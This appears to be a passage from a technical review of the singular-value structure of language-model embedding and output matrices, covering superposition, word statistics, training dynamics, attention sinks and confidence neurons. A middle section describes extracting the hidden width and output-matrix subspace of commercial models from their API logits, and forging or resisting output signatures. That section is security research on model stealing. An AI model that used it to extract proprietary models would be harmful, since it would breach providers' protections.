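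To count the represented features, Guo and colleagues applied the participation ratio formula to the squared lengths of the feature vectors instead of the squared singular values. This count can be as large as n. In their experiments it was always larger than d, so even the networks that ignored some features were in superposition.

A simple comparison of costs explains the transition. Ignoring a feature causes an error that does not depend on width. Representing it adds interference, which increases with the number of active features and decreases as 1/d. If E is the average number of active features, the two costs become comparable at a critical width of about

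d* ≈ E × log(n/E)

up to a constant factor. For E = 50 and n = 10,000, this gives about 265. Below the critical width, the loss falls slowly as the network gets wider. Above it, the loss falls approximately as 1/d, as in the strong regime of Liu and colleagues. Moderately unequal frequencies raise the critical width because the rarest features are the last to get vectors.

The derivation assumes that many features are active at once but that they are a tiny fraction of the total, and it treats interference as Gaussian noise. Applying the formula to a language model would require knowing E and n, which counting tokens does not provide. Guo and colleagues cite a related result by Sarkar and Deka (2026), who trained narrow networks to imitate a language model. The loss of those networks levelled off when their width was below a critical value given by a formula of the same form.

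### Embeddings as a factorisation of word statistics

In the toy model, features are independent, so if they are also equally frequent, nothing makes any direction stronger than the others. But words such as "dog" and "cat" are not independent, because they follow many of the same contexts, which can make the spectrum uneven.

Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg made the connection precise in 2014 for word2vec, an earlier method that learns vectors by predicting which words occur near each other. For each word w and nearby word c, the pointwise mutual information is

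PMI(w, c) = log(P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)))

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of two words is positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance. Levy and Goldberg showed that, if the vectors have enough dimensions, word2vec's main training method implicitly factorises the table of PMI values, so that the dot products of the learned vectors equal those values shifted by a constant.

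*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) derives a related result. If a token never follows a context in the training text, its ideal probability in that context is zero, which a softmax can only approach as the gap between logits keeps growing. During long training, the logits therefore split into a finite part that encodes how often each possible token follows a context, and a growing part that depends only on which tokens can follow it. Eventually the growing part determines the directions of the token vectors and hidden states.

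A table approximates this growing part. It has a row for each token and a column for each context, with a 1 if the token ever follows the context and a 0 otherwise. Subtracting each column's mean then removes a constant that does not affect the softmax. If the SVD of this centered table is UΣVᵀ, the unembedding matrix approaches a multiple of U√Σ, apart from a rotation of the hidden space. Its singular values are therefore proportional to the square roots of the table's, so a 100-fold difference between two of the table's singular values becomes a 10-fold difference in the matrix.

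Suppose "dog" and "cat" both follow "The animal was a", "rose" and "pine" both follow "The plant was a", and each of the four words also follows one context of its own. The centred table has three nonzero singular values. The largest, √3 ≈ 1.73, corresponds to the direction separating animals from plants. The other two are both 1 and correspond to the directions separating "dog" from "cat" and "rose" from "pine". With ten general contexts for animals and ten for plants, the largest value rises to √21 ≈ 4.58, while the other two stay at 1. In this theory, a distinction that applies across many different contexts has a large singular value, so broad categories tend to come first.

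Zhao, Behnia and colleagues tested their result on a four-layer transformer of width 128, using a vocabulary of 104 tokens and text with about 400 distinct contexts. After they trained the model almost to the lowest possible loss, the similarities between its token vectors closely resembled those predicted from the data.

The theory assumes that the model width d is at least the vocabulary size V, that the layers can produce any hidden state for any context, and that training continues almost to the minimum loss with a vanishing penalty on large weights. GPT-2 small does not meet the first assumption, because its V is 65 times d. *Training Dynamics of Large State-Transition Models* (2026) calls it an open question whether embeddings trained from random starting values can predict accurately when d is smaller than V, and studies this question in a model without attention.

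The square root also depends on an assumption that the theory makes by penalising the unembedding matrix and the hidden states equally, which divides the strength of each direction equally between them. Multiplying the unembedding matrix by an invertible matrix, and the hidden states by its inverse, leaves every logit unchanged but can change the unembedding matrix's singular values. A real transformer has no such penalty on its hidden states, so text statistics do not fully determine the spectrum of its unembedding matrix.

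### Strong directions first

*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) also derives the order in which a simplified model learns these directions. Zhao and Thrampoulidis replaced the usual loss with squared error, gave each context its own freely adjustable vector, and assumed small starting weights and a small learning rate. This makes training equivalent to training a two-layer linear network, whose dynamics Andrew Saxe and colleagues had already solved. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) uses these dynamics to explain how a network can learn broad categories before finer ones.

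Let σ be a direction's singular value in the table and s its current strength in the model's logits. With a suitable unit of time, s grows at the rate

ds/dt = 2s(σ − s)

While s is small, it grows almost exponentially at a rate of 2σ, and it levels off as it approaches σ. This takes a time roughly proportional to 1/σ. If every direction in the example with ten general contexts per category starts at a strength of 0.001, the animal-plant direction reaches half its final strength at time 0.92, and the other two at time 3.45.

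Because the directions grow at different times, the effective rank first falls and then rises. At the start, the three directions are equally weak and the effective rank of the unembedding matrix is 3. By time 2, only the animal-plant direction has reached full strength, and the effective rank has fallen to 1.8. It rises to 2.8 by the end of training. An uneven spectrum can therefore reflect strong patterns in the text, directions that the model has not finished learning, or both.

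The derivation does not cover cross-entropy, the loss that language models use. Under cross-entropy, the growth of each direction depends on the others. Zhao and Thrampoulidis instead trained a two-layer transformer on short sentences about organisms. The model separated animals from plants by epoch 20 and learned finer distinctions, such as which organisms live in water, between epochs 40 and 200. This matches the predicted order, but only for one small, artificial dataset.

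A direction in the theory also need not match a category that a person would recognise. In the four-word example, the directions separating "dog" from "cat" and "rose" from "pine" have the same singular value, so an SVD may return mixtures of them. One mixture could give positive scores to "dog" and "rose" and negative scores to "cat" and "pine", while the other gives positive scores to "dog" and "pine" and negative scores to the other two. Neither mixture has an obvious meaning, but the two signs together identify each word. Zhao and Thrampoulidis likewise found that single directions were mostly uninterpretable in tables built from children's stories and Wikipedia text, with 1,000 tokens and 10,000 contexts each. Grouping words by their signs on the first five to seven directions, however, produced groups such as past-tense verbs, names and months.

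### When every context is unique

These theories predict categories only if different contexts share next tokens, but in real text almost every long context occurs once and has one next token. If the two general contexts are removed from the four-word example, all three singular values are 1 and "dog" is no longer closer to "cat" than to "rose". When each context has only one next token, the spectrum can still be uneven, but only because some tokens are more frequent than others. An uneven spectrum alone is therefore not evidence that a model has learned categories.

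In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied how models can learn categories from such data. In their simplest artificial language, each input contained a unique number, a shade of red or blue, and a variant of one of four shapes. The model had to predict one of eight labels, such as "red circle". The labels did not indicate that "red circle" had more in common with "red square" than with "blue star".

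Early in training, the transformers' final hidden states nevertheless grouped inputs by colour and shape. At epoch 30, the more attributes two inputs shared, the more similar their hidden states were in the largest model. By epoch 10,000, this grouping had weakened, and the hidden states of inputs with different labels were becoming equally far apart. Models trained on two more complex languages also organised their hidden states by category early on. In the simplest language, the largest models showed both stages most clearly, so a lack of width does not explain the early grouping.

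The two arrangements have different spectra. Ignoring one direction common to all labels, if similarity equals the number of shared attributes, the squared singular values are in the ratio 4:2:2:2. The first direction separates the colours and the other three separate the shapes, which gives an effective rank of about 4. Eight equally separated labels need seven equally strong directions, so the effective rank is 7. In this case, a higher effective rank means the model has lost structure it had learned earlier.

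Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis reproduced both stages in a model that has no attention and simply adds up the vectors of the input tokens, then scales the sum to length 1. They proved that, under certain starting conditions, the first training step moves the hidden states towards grouping by shared attributes. They also proved that the labels end up equally separated if training reaches the lowest possible loss. Without the scaling step, the model kept the grouping by attributes.

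They measured hidden states rather than embedding matrices, and their models saw the same examples thousands of times. Language models usually see most of their training text only once or a few times, so they may never reach the second stage. In real text, short contexts also recur, followed by different tokens. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis leave open whether these few shared contexts are enough to establish categories that the model then applies to longer contexts.

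## Model width seen in a model's outputs

Anyone who can collect enough of a model's logits can work out its width without seeing its weights. In 2024, two research groups did this with commercial models whose developers had not published the width. The method counts the singular values of the model's logits rather than those of the unembedding matrix.

### Counting the singular values of a table of logits

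Because of the softmax bottleneck, a table with one row of logits per prompt has at most d nonzero singular values, however many rows it has. Once the table has d independent rows, every further row is a weighted sum of them.

The toy model for "hot", "warm", "cool" and "cold" has a width of 2. Three prompts with the hidden states (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) give these logits:

| | hot | warm | cool | cold |
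|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Prompt 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The third row is the sum of the first two, so the third singular value is 0. The other two are √96 ≈ 9.8 and √10 ≈ 3.16. Real logits contain rounding errors, so the third value would not be exactly zero. If the first logit of prompt 3 were 4.01 instead of 4, it would be about 0.003. The first singular value would still be about 3 times the second, and the second about 1,000 times the third, so the sharp drop would still come after the second value.

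*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) also looks for the largest ratio between neighbouring singular values. For Pythia-1.4B, whose width is 2,048, the number of sizeable singular values grew with the number of prompts up to about 2,048 and then stopped. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, a short note by Khilar (2026), reports a toy model of width 64 whose singular values fall by 14 orders of magnitude after the 64th. Noise as large as the logits reduced the drop to a factor of 2.6, but it still came after the 64th value.

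Commercial services that report scores usually give log probabilities rather than logits, but subtracting their average over the vocabulary gives the centred logits, which serve just as well. (The toy model is an exception. Centring removes one of its two directions, so its count would fall to 1.)

### How the final normalisation shifts the count

LayerNorm removes one direction from every hidden state, which leaves d − 1 dimensions. The learned scale γ does not add a dimension, but the learned shift β usually restores the count to d. For example, the points (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2) lie on a line that does not pass through the origin, so as vectors they span a plane. Subtracting the first point from the other two leaves (0, 1) and (0, 2), which span only a line.

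Subtracting the average logit vector from every row of the table cancels β in the same way, so the count drops from d to d − 1 in a model with LayerNorm but stays at d in a model with RMSNorm. Carlini and colleagues found this drop in GPT-2 and Pythia but not in LLaMA, which uses RMSNorm. They also found it in two commercial OpenAI models, ada and babbage, which suggests that both use LayerNorm.

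### Widths recovered from open and commercial models

Carlini and colleagues tested the count on six open models, then on five OpenAI models with the company's permission:

| Model | Width from the count | Actual width |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 757 | 768 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,599 | 1,600 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,047 | 2,048 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA-7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA-65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |
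| OpenAI ada | 1,024 | confirmed by OpenAI |
| OpenAI babbage | 2,048 | confirmed by OpenAI |
| OpenAI babbage-002 | 1,536 | confirmed by OpenAI |
| OpenAI gpt-3.5-turbo (two versions) | withheld | confirmed by OpenAI |

The counts for the open models have a margin of error of 1 or 2. LayerNorm may explain why two of the counts are one too low, although Pythia-6.9B also uses LayerNorm and its count was the full 4,096. OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the width of gpt-3.5-turbo.

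Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) developed the same idea independently in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. In Pythia models with widths from 512 to 1,024, the singular values dropped exactly at the model's width, d. In nearly 6,000 outputs from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo, the drop came between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and because corrupted outputs can only add dimensions.

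This guess is much less secure than the widths OpenAI confirmed. It is correct only if at least 504 outputs, more than 8% of those collected, were corrupted, and OpenAI's babbage-002 has a width that is not a power of two. Finlayson and colleagues also inferred that gpt-3.5-turbo had about 7 billion active parameters, since most known models of width 4,096 are about that size. They acknowledged that the total parameter count could be much higher if only part of the network runs for each token.

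After Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies, OpenAI and Google changed their programming interfaces to prevent such measurements or make them more expensive. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) reports that services that reveal token probabilities have since become increasingly rare. A provider could also disguise the width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 small look 1,024 dimensions wide by adding weak extra directions to the output matrix and feeding them random noise.

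### What the count measures

Since the table of logits is the product HWᵀ, a count of d means that both the hidden states H and the unembedding matrix W have rank d. If the count is lower, at least one of them has rank below d, but the count does not show which.

GPT-2 small is the only model in the table of results whose count, 757, falls clearly below its width, 768. To find out why, Carlini and colleagues decomposed the model's final hidden states for 10,000 prompts and again found only 757 directions. When they ran the model in double precision, all 768 directions appeared, but the smallest dozen or so singular values were much smaller than the rest. They describe this as the embedding matrix W having rank 757, but they decomposed the hidden states H. The result therefore shows that the hidden states have very small components along some directions, and W could still have full rank.

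The count can also be far higher than the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states. Khilar built a toy model of width 64 whose hidden states were a nonlinear function of only 8 numbers. The count from the singular values was 40, while the estimated intrinsic dimension was 7 or 8.

The count also does not give the effective rank of W, because two models with the same width but very different singular values would give the same count. Carlini and colleagues reconstructed the output matrices of ada and babbage almost exactly, but only up to multiplication by an unknown d by d matrix, which can change every singular value.

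### Output geometry as a signature

A single output can identify the model that produced it, because two models are very unlikely to have logits that lie in the same d-dimensional subspace. Finlayson and colleagues found that an output from one training checkpoint of Pythia-70M lay in that checkpoint's subspace but not in those of the checkpoints just before and after.

This signature is easy to forge, because any weighted sum of known outputs lies in the same subspace. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses a second constraint, which comes from the final normalisation. Before the scale γ is applied, RMSNorm gives every hidden state nearly the same length, so the hidden states lie approximately on a sphere. Multiplying by γ and the unembedding matrix W stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid. For centred logits, its axis lengths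 are proportional to the singular values of W after centring and folding in γ.

They tested this on OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS. They first moved each model's outputs into the other models' subspaces, which forges the simpler signature. The outputs were still several orders of magnitude closer to the ellipsoid of the model that produced them than to any other model's.

In principle, a model's outputs reveal the whole spectrum of its prepared output matrix. For a model with 1 million parameters and a width of 64, Finlayson and colleagues fitted the ellipsoid and recovered singular values close to the true ones. But the computation grows with the sixth power of the width, so a width of 4,096 would take about 69 billion times as much. An outsider using known methods can find a large model's width but not the effective rank of its output matrix.

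The 2026 paper on token rankings uses only the order of the tokens, not their probabilities. Low rank makes most rankings unreachable, so the set of rankings a model can produce also identifies it. Finlayson and colleagues took 100 full rankings from a Pythia-70M checkpoint and trained the model for one more step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001. The updated model could not produce any of the 100 rankings.

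Width limits these rankings much as it limits probabilities. When the test required only the first k tokens to be in the right order among themselves, nearly all the other models failed once k was just above the width. This fits the earlier argument that a model of width d can generally set the ratios between at most d + 1 probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues also prove that finding a matrix that can produce a given set of rankings is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. It is still unknown whether someone could forge individual rankings without such a matrix.

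### Low rank across prompts and continuations

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, study a larger table of logits, whose rank the width does not limit in practice. It has one row for each prompt h. Its columns are pairs of a continuation f and a possible next token z, and the entry is

L(h, (f, z)) = centred logit of token z after the text h followed by f

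With a single continuation, the table contains only next-token logits, and its rank is at most d. Each additional continuation adds a block of columns computed from new hidden states, which can raise the rank by up to d. With 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations, even a model of width 1 could produce a table of rank 10,000, the maximum for a table with 10,000 rows.

Golowich and colleagues built tables of roughly this size from short pieces of Wikipedia text. They used OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B, Llama-1B, Gemma-1B and Mamba-1.4B, which is not a transformer. To save memory, they kept only the 50 most likely next tokens for each continuation. In every model, the i-th singular value fell roughly as a power law:

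sᵢ ≈ C / i^α

The exponent α was 0.536 for OLMo-7B and between 0.561 and 0.573 for the other four. For OLMo-1B before any training it was 0.374.

They also measured how well low-rank versions of the table preserve predictions, by truncating its SVD at ranks from 5 to 500 and converting the approximate logits to probabilities over the 50 tokens. The error was the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the model's own probabilities, averaged over all pairs of prompts and continuations. This error fell approximately as a power law in the rank, and tables with up to 16 times fewer entries gave similar curves. The untrained model showed no consistent power law.

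If the exponent is above 1/2, a fixed rank captures any given share of the sum of squares, however large the table becomes, but below 1/2 the required rank grows in proportion to the table's size. Golowich and colleagues therefore expect the low-rank structure to persist in tables far too large to compute.

But exponents this close to 1/2 give only a weak guarantee of low approximate rank. If the singular values followed the power law exactly in an unlimited table, an exponent of 0.536 would put half the sum of squares in the first 9,000 or so directions, and reaching 90% would take about 40 trillion. With an exponent of 0.573, those numbers drop to about 70 and 4 million. Golowich and colleagues note that the fitted exponent tends to fall slightly as the table grows. The evidence for low approximate rank is good at the sizes they tested, but extending that finding to all possible text is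 speculative.

This structure changes during training, even though the width stays fixed. In OLMo-1B, the error at a given rank dropped sharply early in training and then rose slowly towards its final value. The early drop could occur without the model having learned a rich structure, because predictions that depend only weakly on the prompt would also be easy to approximate. In the extreme case, a model that ignored the prompt would give identical rows and a table of rank 1.

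Comparisons between models are stronger evidence that the structure reflects the text and what the models learned from it. In a low-rank table, some prompts' rows are approximately weighted sums of other prompts' rows. Golowich and colleagues found that these relations overlapped between every pair of trained models, including Mamba and the transformers, much more than expected by chance. Within OLMo-1B, the relations also largely held when shuffled, meaningless tokens replaced the continuations.

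These relations are accurate enough to generate text. For each of 50 target prompts, Golowich and colleagues expressed its row as a weighted sum of the rows for 40,000 other prompts. They then generated 15 tokens by applying the same weights to OLMo-1B's logits for the other prompts, each followed by the tokens generated so far. The total divergence from the model's own predictions over the 15 tokens was 2.85, compared with 6.46 for an earlier checkpoint of the same model. When they computed the weights from next-token logits alone, the total rose to 10.79. Those weights did well on the first token but much worse on later ones, because fitting the next token does not guarantee fitting what follows it.

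## What the singular directions of released models contain

A model's outputs can reveal its width but not what its singular directions represent. Anyone with the weights can list the tokens that score highest along a direction and look for a theme, and most published interpretations rely on such lists. A few experiments test the directions by removing them or the signals carried along them, and the results don't always match what the lists suggest.

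### Reading a direction from its tokens

To interpret a singular direction, one sorts the tokens by their scores on it and looks for what the twenty highest-scoring tokens have in common, and likewise the twenty lowest-scoring. Both groups matter because the sign of a direction is arbitrary.

In GPT-2 small, the first singular direction is almost exactly the direction of the mean token vector, and every token's score on it has the same sign. The longest and shortest token vectors tend to have the most extreme scores, and common tokens have shorter vectors on average, so the first direction partly sorts tokens by frequency. Coordinate 138 of the hidden state also follows token frequency and contributes a lot to the first direction. The learned scales in many of the model's layers amplify this coordinate, which suggests that those layers use it. But coordinate 138, vector length and the first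 direction match only partly, so it isn't clear which of them, if any, is how the model represents frequency.

The second and third directions separate tokens that begin with a space from tokens that don't. (GPT-2 has one token for "dog" and another for " dog".) A plot of all 50,257 tokens on these two directions shows two distinct clusters. This interpretation is safer than most because it is based on the whole vocabulary, whereas a list of twenty tokens covers only 0.04% of it.

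### Where GPT-2 keeps positions

GPT-2's position vectors and the token vectors they are added to mostly use different directions, which limits interference between them. About 30 singular directions capture nearly all the variation in the 1,024 position vectors. The overlap of a token direction vⱼ with these 30 directions is the squared length of its projection onto the subspace they span. It lies between 0 and 1, and would average about 0.04 (30/768) for random directions. In GPT-2 small, the overlap is largest for the token matrix's directions with the smallest singular values.

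The position vectors also overlap slightly with the strongest token directions, probably because the mean token vector is far from zero mainly on the coordinates where the position vectors vary.

The layers after the embedding also process token and position directions differently. In the first layer, the query and key matrices are sensitive to the strongest position direction. The first feed-forward matrix responds to the strong token directions and only weakly to the position directions. The model may therefore still use a direction in which token vectors hardly vary.

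### Directions inside the layers

The unembedding matrix can also convert the singular directions of matrices inside the layers into token scores. In GPT-2 medium, one attention head in layer 22 has a direction whose top tokens concern fire and another whose top tokens concern ice. The top tokens for random matrices show no such themes. The first singular direction of a layer's matrix nearly always has the most frequent tokens at one end and the least frequent at the other.

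The number of directions found to have a theme depends on who labels them. People labelled 40 directions in each of GPT-2 medium's 24 feed-forward input matrices and found themes less often among the weaker directions. GPT-3 labelled the first 30 directions of the feed-forward matrices in three sizes of GPT-2 and found themes in 70 to 80% of them, with no decline among the weaker ones. However, GPT-3 also tended to assign themes to meaningless lists, and a second prompt that checked its answers only partly corrected this.

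Deleting a direction is a better test of its role than labelling it. When the next word in a prompt should be "fire", deleting the fire direction from the attention head lowers the probability of "fire" more than deleting the head's other directions does, and deleting the ice direction raises it. These effects are specific, but a deletion in one head or feed-forward layer is rarely enough to change the text the model generates, apparently because many layers contribute to the same prediction.

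A mathematical objection applies to all interpretations of single directions. When two singular values are equal, the SVD can return any rotation of the two directions, as in the earlier example with "dog", "cat", "rose" and "pine". When the values are close but not equal, the directions are determined, but a small change to the matrix can rotate them a lot. For example, a matrix with rows (10, 0) and (0, 9.9) has singular directions along the two coordinates. Changing both zeros to 0.1 rotates these directions by 32 degrees. If the 9.9 were 5, the same change would rotate them by about 1 degree.

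Many attention heads have long runs of similar singular values. Within each run, only the subspace that the directions span together is stable. This may matter less than it seems for heads that specialise in a broad topic. If every direction of a head concerns law, for instance, any rotation of those directions will still produce lists of legal words, but the division into courts, prisons and insurance could be arbitrary.

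### Three output matrices and their interpretation

Miyashita inspected the top 20 tokens in each of the 30 strongest directions of three output matrices. Miyashita measured how alike these tokens are with the Vocabulary Cluster Score, the average cosine similarity between their rows of the matrix.

| Model | First singular value divided by second | Mean cluster score | Highest cluster score | Tokens in the highest-scoring direction |
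|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.90 | 0.14 | 0.30 | punctuation and words such as "and" and "the" |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.82 | 0.39 | 0.88 | English spellings from before the nineteenth century |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.92 | 0.25 | 0.64 | Korean characters |

The paper is inconsistent about the highest scores. The text gives two other Qwen directions a score of 0.66, and the appendix gives GPT-OSS's first direction 0.41. The appendix lists fifteen tokens per direction instead of twenty, which might explain the GPT-OSS discrepancy but not the Qwen one.

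Miyashita interprets the three spectra as reflecting three design philosophies: a few dominant and coherent directions in Gemma, broad and lightly curated coverage in Qwen, and a graduated hierarchy of functions in GPT-OSS. Miyashita also suggests that Google may have trained Gemma to concentrate its spectrum, but calls this unverified speculation.

The ratios are weak evidence for any of this because Miyashita did not subtract the mean row. If the first direction is mainly the mean row, as in GPT-2 small, the ratio mostly measures the length of that row, which does not affect predictions in GPT-OSS or Qwen.

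A long mean row also raises the cluster scores, since it makes any two rows more similar. The paper gives no score for randomly chosen tokens, but its other numbers limit how large this effect could be. For each token, Miyashita sums the absolute values of s·u over all directions. This sum can't exceed √d times the length of the token's row, so its published mean and standard deviation set a minimum for the matrix's sum of squares. The first direction can therefore hold at most about 6% of the sum of squares in GPT-OSS, 21% in Qwen and 43% in Gemma. These are only upper limits, but the mean cluster scores rise in the same order, so much of the difference between them could come from the mean row.

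The themes have no baseline either. Token lists from a matrix with shuffled rows would show how easily a reader finds themes like these by chance. Miyashita describes GPT-OSS's eighth direction, which includes INTERNAL, VALID and REQUIRED, as formal specification vocabulary. The longer list in the appendix adds SINGLE, SOME, GLOBAL and LOCAL, and the simplest feature all these tokens share is that they are in capitals. The third direction supposedly holds attributes and categories, but its list includes the fragments "Perman" and "Stabil", and its cluster score is only about 0.1. In the twenty-seventh, "auditor" appears with "evangel", "imperson", "vamp" and "sabot". Miyashita sees concepts of authority and its subversion, but the fragments could equally be the beginnings of words for kinds of people, such as "evangelist" and "saboteur".

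### What the lists say about training data

The old spellings in Gemma's strongest directions may be rare in its training text, so they are not enough to support Miyashita's conclusion that the text contained a large volume of historical documents. An SVD counts every token once, so a direction can be strong just because many rare tokens have similar rows. The output rows of tokens that never occur in training can be nearly identical, so we would also expect the old spellings to have very similar rows if they were rare.

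The tokens must have been common enough in the text used to build the tokeniser to get their own vocabulary entries, but that text may differ in composition from the training text. Several other strong Gemma directions contain strings that look like pieces of program code, such as "MigrationBuilder" and "AssemblyCulture".

In the same paper, Miyashita uses the sum of a token's absolute scores to detect "glitch tokens", which make a model behave erratically because they were too rare in its training text. Many Qwen tokens, including Thai words and Hebrew sequences, have nearly the same very low sum, and Miyashita attributes this to their absence from the training text. In GPT-OSS, the method finds a Chinese token already known to cause problems. But the sum depends heavily on the length of a token's row, so listing the shortest rows might work as well. Miyashita did not test the detector against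 labelled sets of glitch tokens.

The paper's most serious claim is that several of Qwen's directions contain ethically inappropriate vocabulary, which it does not print. Those directions have cluster scores below 0.20, so their top tokens have little in common, and an offensive token could be there by chance. Testing this would require counting the offensive tokens in random lists of twenty tokens from the same vocabulary. Without that comparison, the result shows only that the vocabulary contains such tokens.

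Miyashita also compared models before and after the fine-tuning that teaches them to follow instructions. Gemma's cluster scores changed by less than 0.003. In Qwen, the tokens of the second direction changed from brackets to words in several languages, and Miyashita concludes that fine-tuning reassigned the direction. But the code prints only the top of each list, so a change of sign alone would change which tokens appear. Qwen's second to twentieth singular values are also less than 0.5 apart on average, so small changes in the weights could reorder or mix their directions. Comparing the subspaces spanned by the first 30 directions before and after fine-tuning would avoid both problems.

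### Removing directions from text embeddings

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, tested the link between singular directions and frequent tokens by removing some of the directions. They worked with text embeddings, single vectors that each represent a whole text and let a search engine, for example, compare texts by meaning. When they multiplied a language model's text embedding by the model's unembedding matrix, the highest-scoring tokens were often "the", "a" or a comma, whatever the text was about.

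To find the directions responsible, they first constructed a hidden state ĥ whose logits match the logarithms of the token frequencies p as closely as possible:

W ĥ ≈ log p

They then removed one singular direction at a time from ĥ and measured how much the logits of the 100 most frequent tokens changed. The largest changes came from removing the strongest and the weakest directions.

The result of this first step describes only the matrix and the frequency counts, because ĥ is not a state the model computed. The singular values cancel out, since fitting the frequencies divides the component along vᵢ by sᵢ and computing the logits multiplies it by sᵢ again. The test therefore measures how closely each uᵢ resembles the list of log frequencies. Because Wu and colleagues did not centre that list, any direction with similar scores for all tokens will look important, even though the softmax cancels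 its effect.

The second step used real text embeddings. Wu and colleagues kept a block of directions from the middle of the spectrum and removed the rest from both ends, a filter they call EmbedFilter. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has a width of 896, they kept 448 directions and compared several ways of removing the other half. The scores are averages over 49 datasets from MTEB, a standard benchmark for text embeddings:

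| What was removed from the text embeddings | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.07 |
| Both ends of the spectrum (EmbedFilter) | 54.57 |
| The weakest half of the directions | 53.19 |
| The strongest half | 47.53 |
| The middle half | 47.13 |
| A random half of the coordinates | 49.27 |

Removing only the weakest half of the directions raises the score by 3.12 points, compared with 4.50 for EmbedFilter, while removing the strongest half makes the embeddings worse. The strong directions evidently contain much that is useful for comparing texts, even if they also contribute to frequent tokens. For Mistral-7B, which has a width of 4,096, Wu and colleagues shifted the block of kept directions to start after the first 128. When the block contained half of the directions, nearly all of the removed ones were from the weak end, and the average score rose from 49.47 to 51.50.

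The filter also changed the lists of top tokens. For a text about reading a model's internal activations, Mistral's list changed from a comma, "the" and "in" to words such as "hidden", "activation" and "lens".

Even so, the evidence that token frequency explains the improvement is weaker than the evidence for the improvement itself. Wu and colleagues also tried removing the directions that had affected frequent tokens most in the first step. They regarded this as an upper bound on EmbedFilter's score, but it scored 54.19, slightly below EmbedFilter. Whitening, an older method that equalises the variance of text embeddings in all directions without using token frequencies, scored 53.04. Much of the gain could therefore come from removing components that all the text embeddings share, whether or not they encode frequent tokens. The benchmark also doesn't measure next-token prediction, for which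 a bias towards frequent tokens can be useful.

### Weak directions and attention sinks

*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) found that removing directions with small singular values from the hidden states of Llama 2 can severely damage its predictions, even though these directions barely affect the logits directly. The paper calls the weakest 5% of the unembedding directions "dark", by analogy with dark matter. The 13-billion-parameter model has a width of 5,120, so 256 of its directions are dark.

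Cancedda divided the singular directions into 20 bands of 5%, from strongest to weakest, and removed bands from the hidden states after a chosen layer. The test text was 405 prompts (13,268 tokens). When Cancedda filtered beyond the early layers, the loss stayed high until the filter also kept the weakest band. To check whether removing any direction would have the same effect, Cancedda also removed random ones. Removing only the components that were weak for both the embedding and unembedding matrices raised the loss more than removing random directions did, up to about layer 20 to 25.

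The cause is a mechanism called an attention sink. An attention head takes a weighted average over the current and earlier tokens. The weights must add up to 1, so they can't all be zero, even when none of these tokens has useful information for the head. In such cases, many heads direct most of their attention to the first token, which marks the beginning of the text. In the 13-billion-parameter model, an early feed-forward layer adds a vector of very large magnitude to this token's hidden state, almost entirely within the weakest 5% of directions. Later heads use this vector to direct unneeded attention to the first token, and the last few layers remove the vector.

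Two further experiments support this account. In one, Cancedda swapped the filtered components between different texts, at the same position and layer. The first token is the same in every text and can't receive information from later tokens, so the swap changed every hidden state except the first token's. Under this swap, the weakest band lost its special importance. In the other, Cancedda filtered only the first token, and the band's special importance returned.

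With the weakest 5% of directions kept, the model still worked without many of the others. Removing the next-weakest 25% after layer 12 raised the average loss from 2.47 to 2.74. Cancedda counts this as low, though it corresponds to a 31% increase in perplexity. With 10% of the directions removed after an early layer, the model still wrote coherent sentences about grizzly bears as long as the filter preserved the attention sink. When the filter blocked the sink, the model produced strings of letters and numbers. Removing 10% at random also made it repeat itself, so text generated from a single prompt is weaker evidence than the losses.

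Cancedda found similar results in the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 but did not test other model families. Some tokens later in a text also attract a lot of attention, and their hidden states have unusually large components in the weak directions. These hidden states don't resemble the first token's, and Cancedda could not determine whether the later tokens are also attention sinks.

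### Weak directions and confidence

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, describe another use for weak directions, in the last layer. After they folded in the final normalisation, GPT-2 small's unembedding matrix had singular values close to zero from about the 755th onwards. A hidden state can therefore change a great deal along roughly a dozen directions with almost no direct effect on any logit. A matrix's null space is the set of directions it sends exactly to zero, so these directions form an approximate null space.

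Folding may also explain why Carlini and colleagues found only 757 directions in the same model's final hidden states. If the learned scale γ shrinks some components almost to zero, the folded matrix has tiny singular values, and the scaled hidden states barely vary in those directions.

Stolfo and colleagues studied six neurons in the last feed-forward layer that write almost exclusively into this near-null space. These "entropy neurons" have large output weights, even though training penalises large weights, so they presumably do something useful. They act through the final normalisation, which divides the hidden state by its standard deviation. For example, if we ignore the subtraction of the mean, a hidden state with a useful component of 3 and nothing in the near-null space has length 3. If a neuron adds a component of 4 in the near-null space, the length grows to 5, and the useful component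 after normalisation is 3/5 of what it would have been. A gap of 5 between two logits then shrinks to 3. If these are the only two tokens, the probability of the likelier one falls from 99.3% to 95.3%, but their order stays the same.

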